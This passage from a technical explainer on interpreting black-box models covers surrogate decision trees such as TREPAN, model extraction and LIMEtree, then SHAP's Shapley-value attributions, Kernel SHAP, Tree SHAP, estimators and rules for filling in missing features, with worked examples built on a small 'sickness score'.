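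TREPAN can also split on an m-of-n test, which is true when at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold, such as at least two of "smoker", "over 50" and "high blood pressure". It finds the best single-feature test, then tries adding conditions to it, with or without raising $m$. For the sickness score, one split on "at least one of fever and cough" gives leaves of 0 and 4 and an $R^2$ of 2/3, compared with 1/18 for a split on fever alone.

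Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned from the true labels. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and classifying members of Congress from their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
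| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees predicted the true labels better than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Imitating a good model can therefore produce a better tree than learning directly from the data, probably because the network can label many more cases for training. On promoters, TREPAN's accuracy was higher than its fidelity, so the tree was right and the network wrong in at least 1.9% of cases. These disagreements raise the tree's accuracy, but they are errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

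One m-of-n test may contain several conditions, so counting tests can understate the size of a tree. Counting every condition, TREPAN's trees were much smaller than C4.5's only for protein-coding DNA, with 36 conditions against 155. They were slightly larger for votes and heart disease and twice as large for promoters. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a stand-in for readability and did not test the trees on readers.

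### Model extraction

TREPAN's invented cases ignore the links between features. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani addressed part of this problem by first fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This distribution describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole population. If one cluster holds older patients with high cholesterol and another holds younger patients with low cholesterol, the samples will show cholesterol rising with age.

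At each node, the algorithm draws new cases that satisfy the tests so far, labels them with the black box and picks the split with the largest gain. Drawing from the whole population and discarding unsuitable cases would be wasteful. After ten even splits, only about one case in a thousand would qualify. Bastani and colleagues instead sample directly from the relevant region. If the tests require each feature $i$ to lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$, the weight $\phi_j$ of cluster $j$ changes to

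$$\tilde\phi_j \propto \phi_j \prod_{i} q_{ji},$$

where $q_{ji}$ is the probability that feature $i$ falls between its two limits for a case drawn from cluster $j$. The product is the chance that such a case passes all the tests. The algorithm picks a cluster using the new weights, then draws each feature from a bell curve cut off at the two limits.

Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, the surrogate tree converges to the one the greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. Taking enough samples therefore removes sampling error, but the greedy tree may still not be the best of its size, and a tree of that size may fit the black box poorly.

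The method beat CART in every comparison, though many of the gains were modest. CART was trained only on the original training inputs, with the black box's labels. A shorter version of the work, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), limited both kinds of tree to 31 nodes and measured fidelity with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For a random forest trained on breast cancer data, the extracted tree scored 0.957 and CART 0.945. Against the true labels, the forest scored 0.966, the extracted tree 0.942 and CART 0.934. The fidelity gap was larger on a prostate cancer dataset of 97 patients, where the extracted tree scored 0.900 against a forest and CART scored 0.818.

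Some black boxes were harder to imitate than others. On data about students' grades, which run from 0 to 20, the extracted tree's mean squared error was 0.40 when measured against a random forest's predictions but 4.27 against a neural network's. An error of 4.27 means that the tree's predictions typically differed from the network's by about two grade points.

One test used a control policy that moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The extracted tree chose the same action as the policy in 86.8% of test states, compared with 83.8% for CART's tree. But when the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree received a reward of 190.0, close to the policy's 200.0, while CART's received 35.6. An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, but in a task like this a few of them can end the run.

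### What a tree shows that a list of weights does not

A seven-node tree summarised much of the cart policy. The tree moved the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity was at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. A list of weights could have ranked velocity and angle, but not given the cut-offs or shown that both conditions had to hold. The rule also treats left and right differently. Bastani and colleagues traced this to the simulation, in which the cart tends to start by moving left, so the policy had little experience of the other direction.

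Trees can also isolate a pattern that affects only some people. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on preventing diabetes. The forest was giving low scores to people who might still need that care. The correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was +0.008 across all patients but −0.098 within this group. None of the diagnoses in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important features by a standard score. The forest itself was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against actual diagnoses, so the tree was more useful for finding faults in the forest than for learning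 about diabetes.

With the students' grades, for example, gender appeared at the fourth or fifth level in 7 of 10 trees extracted from random forests, below other grades and past failures. In one tree, the group in which gender made a difference contained 39% of the students but accounted for 67% of the overall gender gap in predictions. A tree cut off after three levels would have missed this difference. A feature's absence from the tree also doesn't prove that the model ignores it. In the three trees where gender did not appear, the forests' average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 grade points.

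People can use trees of this size, at least with some training. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about a 31-node tree and a shorter list of if-then rules, both extracted from the diabetes forest. The students answered more accurately with the tree. When asked which parts of the model applied to a particular group, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list, where each rule applies only if no earlier one does.

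### Reading too much into the structure

*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) gives two common rules of thumb for reading a surrogate tree. Features that appear high up and often are probably important, and features directly above or below one another may interact. Hall illustrates both rules on simulated data with a known formula, but warns that there are few guarantees and that users should always report the tree's error.

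The rule about interactions is easy to misapply. If the sickness score were $5F + 5C$, with no interaction, an exact tree would still test fever and then cough, as it does for the real model. The two trees would differ only in their leaf values. Fever would add 5 points on both sides of the cough test, whereas in the real model it adds 5 on one side and subtracts 3 on the other.

Thresholds can mislead in a similar way. A tree that imitates a smoothly rising score has to cut it into steps. A reader may conclude that the score jumps at an income of 30,000, even though the model gives almost the same score at 29,900 and 30,100.

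The tree's structure may not be unique. For the sickness score, a tree can test fever first or cough first. Both trees reproduce every score, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them, but a reader who takes the top feature to be the most important will draw opposite conclusions from them. Bastani and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that such ties don't occur.

When two splits are nearly tied, a slightly different sample can reverse their order and change everything below them. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 samples for each split, and 67% matched with 20,000. For an older method that discards unsuitable samples, the figures were 22% and 25% respectively. Hall recommends cross-validation as a check, which means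 refitting the tree to different parts of the data and comparing the errors. This can expose an unstable fit, but trees with equal errors may still have different rules.

### Trees around a single prediction

*Understanding surrogate explanations* points out that a tree can be simpler if it only has to match the black box near one case. LIMEtree applies this idea to LIME's perturbations, replacing the linear model with a regression tree. An early version, *LIMEtree* (2020), shows what a linear model can miss. An image network gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog, and LIME gave the photograph's two most important patches weights of about 0.41 and 0.33. With only the top patch visible, the probability was 77%. Revealing the second patch raised it by only 4 points, because the two patches carried much of the same information.

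LIMEtree also fits one tree to several classes at once, whereas LIME fits a separate model for each. The journal version of the paper, *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025), explains a network's predictions for a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. The network gave "tennis ball" 99.28% and "golden retriever" 0.67%, but hiding the ball raised the retriever's probability to 97%. The tree also showed that hiding the dog's face and two patches beside the ball, while leaving the ball visible, made "golden retriever" the top class, at 54%. LIME had given the face a large positive weight for that class, which would suggest that hiding the face makes the class less likely.

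Sokol and Flach prove that LIMEtree can match the black box exactly if each string of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one altered input and the black box always returns the same output for the same input. Text and images can meet the first condition, for example if the software always paints hidden image patches black. Tables divided into bins do not meet it, because many different incomes fall in the same bin.

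The tree can offer two levels of guarantee. For the weaker one, the software finds the least altered input that reaches each leaf and replaces the leaf's prediction with the black box's output for that input. Rules and counterfactuals read from the tree are then exact for those inputs, even if the tree is small. Exact answers for every combination require a complete tree, with a leaf for each of the $2^d$ combinations of $d$ features. The dog photograph has eight patches, so its complete tree would need 256 leaves. Such a tree has perfect fidelity but doesn't simplify the network, because it is a lookup table of the network's outputs. Sokol and Flach reply that people don't need to read the whole tree, since software can extract a short counterfactual from a tree of any size.

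Smaller trees also did well in the tests. For the top class in ImageNet photographs, LIME's weighted squared error was 0.037, while trees with two-thirds of the maximum depth had an error of 0.006. However, depth understates a tree's complexity. With nine patches, such a tree has a depth of six and can have 64 leaves, whereas LIME's model has nine coefficients. On tabular data, the ordinary version of LIMEtree still beat LIME, but leaf replacement made the results worse. On a dataset of forest types, its error was 0.456 even at full depth, compared with 0.059 for LIME, because one altered record could not represent all the records in its leaf.

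In a pilot study, eight participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, but all eight rated LIME easy to use and LIMEtree difficult. The study is too small to establish which is more useful, but the results suggest that people can find an explanation easy and still misread it.

Trees are often, but not always, better local surrogates than linear models. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compared linear models with ordinary trees as explanations of a neural network on eight datasets. Trees had the higher $R^2$ on six, most clearly for California house prices (0.890 against 0.297). Linear models had the higher $R^2$ on the other two, diabetes data (0.886 against 0.562) and house prices in Ames, Iowa (0.865 against 0.506), presumably because the network was close to linear around those cases. Neural trees, which replace sharp thresholds with gradual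 ones, did better than ordinary trees on all eight datasets, but their $R^2$ of 0.713 on the Ames data was still below the linear model's. For images, researchers have grown trees on the hidden variables of a variational autoencoder instead of on image patches.

Surrogates need not come from a fitting algorithm. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models after querying them, typically in 16 minutes. Its surrogates had an average error of 0.126 in log-odds, about 3 percentage points for a patient whose predicted risk is near 50%, compared with 0.186 for a human analyst's. Neural networks, with an average $R^2$ of 0.923, were harder to describe than models built from trees, which the researchers had expected to be the hardest.

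## SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

A surrogate tree can reproduce all four rows of the sickness score, but it doesn't give a single figure for the fever's contribution. SHAP calculates one using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together.

### Averaging over orders of joining

Lundberg and Lee use a game in which three men take a quiz and together win one dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. One man gets five right, another gets four and the last gets none, so they win $5.

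Suppose the men join the group one at a time, and each receives whatever he adds to the winnings. If the five-question man arrives before the four-question man, he adds $5 and the four-question man adds nothing. If he arrives after him, the four-question man adds $4 and he adds $1. Each of these happens in half of the six possible orders, so on average the five-question man adds $3 and the four-question man adds $2. The remaining man never adds anything. These averages of $3, $2 and $0 are the men's Shapley values, and they add up to the full $5.

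In general, a game has a set $N$ of $M$ players and a value function $v$, which gives the payoff $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the value player $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The earlier players can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the later ones in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways, so $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ of the $M!$ possible orders meet this condition.

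To explain a prediction, SHAP treats each feature as a player in a game. A coalition is a set of features treated as known, and its value is the model's output when the remaining features are missing. Most models can't run on incomplete inputs, so missing features need substitute values. For the sickness score, the baseline is "no symptoms", so a missing symptom counts as absent. For the patient with both symptoms, the two features can join the coalition in two possible orders.

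| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two shares add up to the score of 2.

### Why this rule and not another

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.
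- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies the shares by the same constant.

All-or-nothing games show why only one rule satisfies these axioms. Such a game pays 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside the group get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the members split the 1 equally. Any game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, so linearity determines the split in every other game. The sickness score, $5F + 5C - 8FC$, is a weighted sum of three all-or-nothing games. The fever gets all of its own 5 points and half of the −8, which again makes 1.

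So the Shapley value divides those −8 points equally. This is a convention, since the model does not determine how to divide them, and some users have reasons to reject it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, point out that the Shapley value treats the players as interchangeable, although knowledge of causes may make some orders of joining meaningless. Their version can exclude those orders and give some of the remaining ones more weight than others. For example, if the fever joins last in three-quarters of cases, its share becomes −1 and the cough's becomes 3, which still add up to 2.

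### The uniqueness theorem of 2017

Lundberg and Lee brought this result into machine learning with three properties of their own. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the shares add up to the model's output for the case. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets no share. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its share in the first model must be at least as large as in the second.

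Consistency is easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small decision trees that predict the risk of a disease. Tree A predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. Tree B adds 10 to Tree A's prediction for anyone with a cough. The four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so the average prediction is 20 for Tree A and 25 for Tree B.

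Ando Saabas's older method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Tree A tests fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. Tree B tests cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 points and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in tree B, yet its share falls from 40 to 25. Shapley values average over both orders, so cough's share rises from 30 in tree A to 35 in tree B, while fever's stays at 30.

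Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties. Their theorem assumes an additive explanation, with one number for each feature, and a fixed rule for handling missing features. Each rule produces its own set of Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the rule as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

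Symmetry is also needed, although Lundberg and Lee considered it redundant. Suppose a rule always adds the fever first, whatever the model. It gives the fever 5 points and the cough −3. These shares add up to 2, a missing symptom gets nothing, and a symptom that adds more to every coalition never gets less. The rule has all three properties, and only symmetry, which requires treating features alike, excludes it. Saabas's method fails the consistency test because the order in which it adds features changes with the tree.

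Dropping the other assumption, that each feature gets one number, gives a fuller explanation. The 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues defines SHAP interaction values, which fill a table with one entry for each feature and two for each pair. For the sickness score, each symptom has a main effect of 5, and the interaction of −8 is split into two entries of −4. These four numbers contain everything in the model's formula, which the shares of 1 and 1 do not. But with 100 features, the table has 10,000 entries.

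### Kernel SHAP

The formula for the Shapley value looks nothing like LIME's regression, but Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear regression with suitable weights has the Shapley values as its coefficients. Econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988. Kernel SHAP uses this regression, and it works with any model. A coalition of $|z'|$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

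For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must match the model exactly at both. Software can enforce both conditions as constraints on the regression. Many versions of Kernel SHAP use very large weights instead, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes as numerically unstable.

For the sickness score, the exact match at the empty coalition sets the starting value to 0, and the match at the full coalition requires $\phi_F + \phi_C = 2$. The two single-symptom coalitions both have weight 1/2, so the regression minimises

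$$\tfrac12(5-\phi_F)^2 + \tfrac12(5-\phi_C)^2.$$

Replacing $\phi_C$ with $2 - \phi_F$ turns this into $\tfrac12(5-\phi_F)^2 + \tfrac12(3+\phi_F)^2$, which is smallest at $\phi_F = 1$. The cough's share is then also 1.

Kernel SHAP differs from LIME mainly in its weights. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are removed. The Shapley kernel instead gives the most weight to coalitions that are almost empty or almost full, because these show what one feature adds alone or to all the others. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

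Kernel SHAP also has to match the model's output for the case and the baseline, while LIME doesn't have to match either. Kernel SHAP has no penalty for complexity, so every feature receives a share, whereas LIME reports only the $K$ features it selected. The table compares Kernel SHAP's fit with the LIME fit in which each missing symptom halves the weight.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score | LIME's fitted score | Kernel SHAP's fitted score |
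|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2.89 | 2 |
| no | yes | 5 | 3.22 | 1 |
| yes | no | 5 | 3.22 | 1 |
| no | no | 0 | 3.56 | 0 |

Kernel SHAP is exact in the first and last rows and 4 points out in the other two. Its coefficients divide up one difference, between 2 and 0, and make poor predictions for patients in between. (LIME with equal weights also gave each symptom +1. With two features the two methods always agree in this way, but with three or more they generally don't.)

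When there are too many coalitions to try, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a random sample of them. *Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates with a small example that the estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows. If the features don't interact, the estimates are exact once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine every coefficient.

### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees without sampling coalitions, because the structure of a tree lets it handle missing features directly. The algorithm follows the branch that matches the case's value when a test uses a known feature, but follows both branches when the feature is missing. It then averages the results from the two branches, weighted by the number of training cases that took each one.

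A decision tree tests for fever and then cough, and its training data contains the four combinations of the two equally often. Its average output is 3 when neither the patient's fever nor cough is known, 3.5 when only one of them is known, and 2 when both are known. The fever changes the output by 0.5 if it becomes known first and by −1.5 if it becomes known last. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.5, and the cough has the same value.

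Earlier, each symptom had a share of +1. The model and the patient are the same, but the baseline has changed from a healthy person, who scores 0, to the average patient, who scores 3. The shares therefore have to add up to −1 instead of +2.

The direct method sends the case down the tree once for every coalition, whereas the 2018 algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues handles all coalitions in one pass.

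1. Go down every branch of the tree, keeping a list of the features tested so far.
2. For each feature on the list, record two numbers. The number $o$ is 1 if the case's own value leads down this path and 0 if it doesn't. The number $z$ is the share of training cases that take this path at the feature's test.
3. Keep a running total of how much of each coalition reaches this point. A coalition passes on the fraction $o$ if it contains the feature and $z$ if it doesn't. Coalitions of different sizes need separate totals, because their Shapley weights differ.
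4. If a feature comes up a second time, undo its earlier entry and replace it with one that covers both tests.
5. At a leaf with output $v$, add $v\,(o_i - z_i)\,w_i$ to the share of each feature $i$ on the path. Here $w_i$ is the weighted total for coalitions of the other features on the path.

The table works through the last step for the fever. In every leaf, $z$ is 1/2 for both symptoms.

| Leaf | Output $v$ | $o - z$ for fever | $w$ | Added to fever's share |
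|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Fever only | 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.625 |
| Cough only | 5 | −1/2 | 3/4 | −1.875 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The total is −0.5, as before. For a model made of many trees, the algorithm adds up the shares from each tree, which the linearity axiom permits.

For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a maximum depth of $D$, the running time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$. The direct method's time grows at least as fast as $TL2^M$. With $M = 100$ features and trees of depth $D = 10$, $D^2$ is 100 and $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$. Lundberg and colleagues took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from such a model with 1,000 trees. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) speeds up the calculation further by reorganising it as polynomial arithmetic.

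Tree SHAP's speed makes it practical to explain whole datasets. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that, for a kidney disease model with 333 features, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the dataset with little noise, and more than three years to produce the interaction values. Tree SHAP's results have no sampling noise, but they are exact only for its own rule for missing features. The software offers another rule that can give different values.

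### Linear models and neural networks

For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature $i$ can be calculated directly as $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the case's value and the average. If a lending model gives 2 points for each year in a job, an applicant with ten years more than average gets a share of 20 points. An applicant with an average number of years gets 0, even though the feature has the same weight for both applicants. LIME's coefficients instead reflect the model's slope, which doesn't depend on the applicant's years in the job.

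Deep SHAP quickly approximates SHAP values for neural networks. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the values inside a network with those produced by a reference input and passes the differences back from the output to the features. Deep SHAP uses average inputs as the reference. It computes Shapley values for each small component of the network, divides them by the change in the component's input to get multipliers, and multiplies these along the connections. Suppose an input 1 unit above its reference raises a hidden value by 3, which raises the output by 6. The multipliers are 3 and 2, so the input's share of the change in output is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6.

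Multiplying along the connections gives the exact Shapley values in a single chain like this one. In a real network, many hidden values combine in nonlinear ways, and this method treats those combinations as linear, so the result may differ from the true Shapley values.

### From single predictions to the whole model

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time, but averaging their absolute values over many predictions can rank the features globally. If the signs were kept, positive and negative values could cancel in the average, as Tree SHAP's values for all four patients show.

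| Patient | Sickness score | Fever's share | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fever only | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cough only | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The fever column averages to 0 because the shares measure departures from the average prediction. The absolute values of the fever and cough shares average to 1 in each column, so the two symptoms are equally important by this measure. The usual global chart shows this average absolute value as a bar for each feature. An absent symptom can also have a share. In the table, not having a cough adds 0.5 points to the score of a patient with a fever, because the model gives the highest scores to patients with a single symptom.

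A feature that shifts every prediction by 1 point has a bar of the same length as one that shifts a single prediction in 100 by 100 points. The summary plot shows the difference between a small effect on everyone and a large effect on a few people. It has a row for each feature, in order of importance, and each row has a dot for every person. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low value of the feature to red for a high one. Dots that would overlap are stacked, so a row is thicker where a SHAP value is more common. For the sickness score, the fever row would have red dots on both sides of zero, a sign that the effect of a fever depends on something else.

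Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot in 2018 for a model that predicts death within 20 years, using health survey records of 9,932 Americans. Age ranked first, and its dots moved smoothly from low risk to high risk as age rose. Blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people whose blood pressure was very high. Several medical measurements had long tails of dots to the right but not to the left, which means that extreme values could greatly raise the predicted risk but not greatly lower it.

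A dependence plot shows a single feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the mortality model, people with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values for it. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

The same arithmetic can divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues used a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the error attributed to one of the rooms changed abruptly when the swap began. The method also uncovered a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed.

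### The comparisons of 2017

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with an older method that estimates each Shapley value separately by sampling. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using only 3 of 100, and repeated every estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model calls than the older method to reach the same accuracy. LIME's estimates sometimes settled on values quite different from the Shapley values. The methods therefore measure different things, but the comparison can't show which is better because it used the Shapley value as the standard.

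Besides asking 30 people to divide the sickness score, they had 52 people divide the quiz winnings among the three men. SHAP again came closer to the most common answer than LIME or DeepLIFT did. A year later, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree that gives a risk of 80 to patients with both symptoms, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average. People most often split it equally, as SHAP does.

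The participants in these small studies considered at most three players, so the results don't show whether anyone can use SHAP values well for a model with 100 features.

### Keeping down the number of model calls

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the value of every coalition of features, about a million values for 20 features and a billion for 30. Each value may take many runs of the model. In experiments on tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues filled in the missing features from 50 background records, so every coalition required 50 runs. SHAP users therefore rely on estimates, except with trees and a few other kinds of model.

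The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, adds features in random orders and averages what each one contributes. Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer model calls, and LeverageSHAP (2025) improves on it by sampling small, medium and large coalitions equally often. Both work better with paired sampling, which samples each coalition together with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. Researchers used paired sampling for years without fully understanding why it helped.

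Fumagalli and colleagues explain it by splitting the value function into two parts. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, while the odd part has opposite signs for the two. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, and paired sampling separates it from the even part, which an estimator can then ignore. In the sickness score, "fever only" and "cough only" are complements and both score 5. If both scored 0, or both scored 100, the shares would still be 1 and 1. The SHAP values for this patient therefore do not reflect the model's most distinctive behaviour, the high score for a single symptom.

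The OddSHAP estimator fits boosted trees to a paired sample of coalitions, uses the trees to find the most important odd interactions, and then runs a regression on those interactions and the single features. RegressionMSR (2025) also fits boosted trees, then corrects for the trees' errors. The table gives the mean squared error of four estimators, each allowed about 100 coalitions per feature. Errors are comparable only within a column. Each rank is a method's position among eleven methods, averaged over eight tasks.

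| Estimator | Film reviews (14 tokens) | Cancer data (30 features) | Crime data (101 features) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

No estimator had the lowest error on every dataset. On the cancer data, where the model was made of trees, a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features had an even lower error than OddSHAP. On the film reviews, where the model was a neural network, that method's error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. OddSHAP also needs enough model calls to detect interactions, and its own calculations slow down when the sample is very large.

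*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error of many estimators depends largely on how they sample coalitions and which simple function they use as a stand-in for the model. Its estimator, EASE, sets both to minimise the main part of the error. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a less exact method, whose estimates centre on a semivalue, a relative of the Shapley value that may weight coalition sizes differently. The two values are guaranteed to be equal only when the features don't interact.

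A cheaper option is to replace the Shapley value with a rule that needs fewer coalitions. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, use only the empty coalition, the full one, each feature alone and each set with one feature removed. For $n$ features that makes $2n + 2$ values, or 42 for 20 features. Each feature starts with the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins last:

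$$b_j = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{j\}) - v(\varnothing) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\bigr].$$

The rule then shares any remainder equally among the features that had an effect in either position. If features interact only in pairs, the result equals the Shapley value, so the shares for the sickness score are again 1 and 1.

Interactions among three or more features can distort ESENSC's values. Suppose a model gives 12 points if features A, B and C are all present, and 1 point for feature D regardless of the others. The Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 1. ESENSC starts with 6, 6, 6 and 1, which total 6 points too many, so it subtracts 1.5 from each. Feature D ends up with −0.5, although it always raises the score. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underrepresent interactions in medium-sized coalitions. In their tests on house prices, ESENSC stayed close to exact SHAP, and closer than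 Kernel SHAP did. But exact values were available only for up to 16 features, and all but eight of those were random noise, which a good model would mostly ignore.

The problem is hardest for language models, because each input token (a word or part of a word) can be a player and every call takes a lot of computation. The film-review excerpts in the OddSHAP tests had only 14 tokens, so Fumagalli and colleagues could run all 16,384 coalitions and check the estimates against exact values. At 100 coalitions per token, a 1,000-token document would take 100,000 calls. One way to reduce the number of calls is to group the input into fewer players. For photographs, the same study used a grid of 16 patches instead of individual pixels.

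Another approach is to assume that only a few combinations of tokens matter much, such as "not" together with "good", and to search for those. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) do this for language models. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs for a sample of coalitions and extracts the largest interactions from the trees, a step that OddSHAP reuses. If many small interactions matter instead, a list of the largest ones will be incomplete, and Shapley values calculated from the fitted trees alone may stay wrong no matter how many calls the user makes to the model.

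## What it means to leave a feature out

SHAP has to fill in the features missing from a coalition, and the attribution depends on how it fills them in. For the patient with both symptoms, each symptom's share was +1 when a missing symptom counted as absent and −0.5 when Tree SHAP averaged over other patients. LIME involves a similar choice when it greys out a patch of an image or draws an income from a different bin.

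### Three rules for filling the gap

Let $x$ be the case, $S$ the known features and $\bar S$ the missing ones. The simplest rule takes the missing values from a single fixed baseline $x'$, such as a healthy patient:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal sampling takes them from randomly chosen records, without regard to the known values, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

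Conditional sampling averages only over values that fit the known ones:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

If the known feature is an age of 12, marginal sampling may fill in a driving licence, but conditional sampling will not. Some papers call marginal sampling "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional sampling "observational" or "on-manifold". The two methods give the same results when the features are independent.

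Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the two agree in 90% of records. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' shares must add up to the difference, 0.5.

| Known features | Value with marginal sampling | Value with conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
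| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. With marginal sampling, $x_2$ never changes the value, so the shares are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With conditional sampling, learning that $x_2 = 1$ makes it 90% likely that $x_1 = 1$, which raises the expected output to 0.9. The shares are then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.2.$$

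A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives shares of 1 and 0, which add up to 1 because the baseline output is 0.

### The case for marginal sampling

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations. But their implementation of Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, so it samples the left-out features from their marginal distribution. Researchers who noticed the mismatch disagreed about whether to correct the software or the definition.

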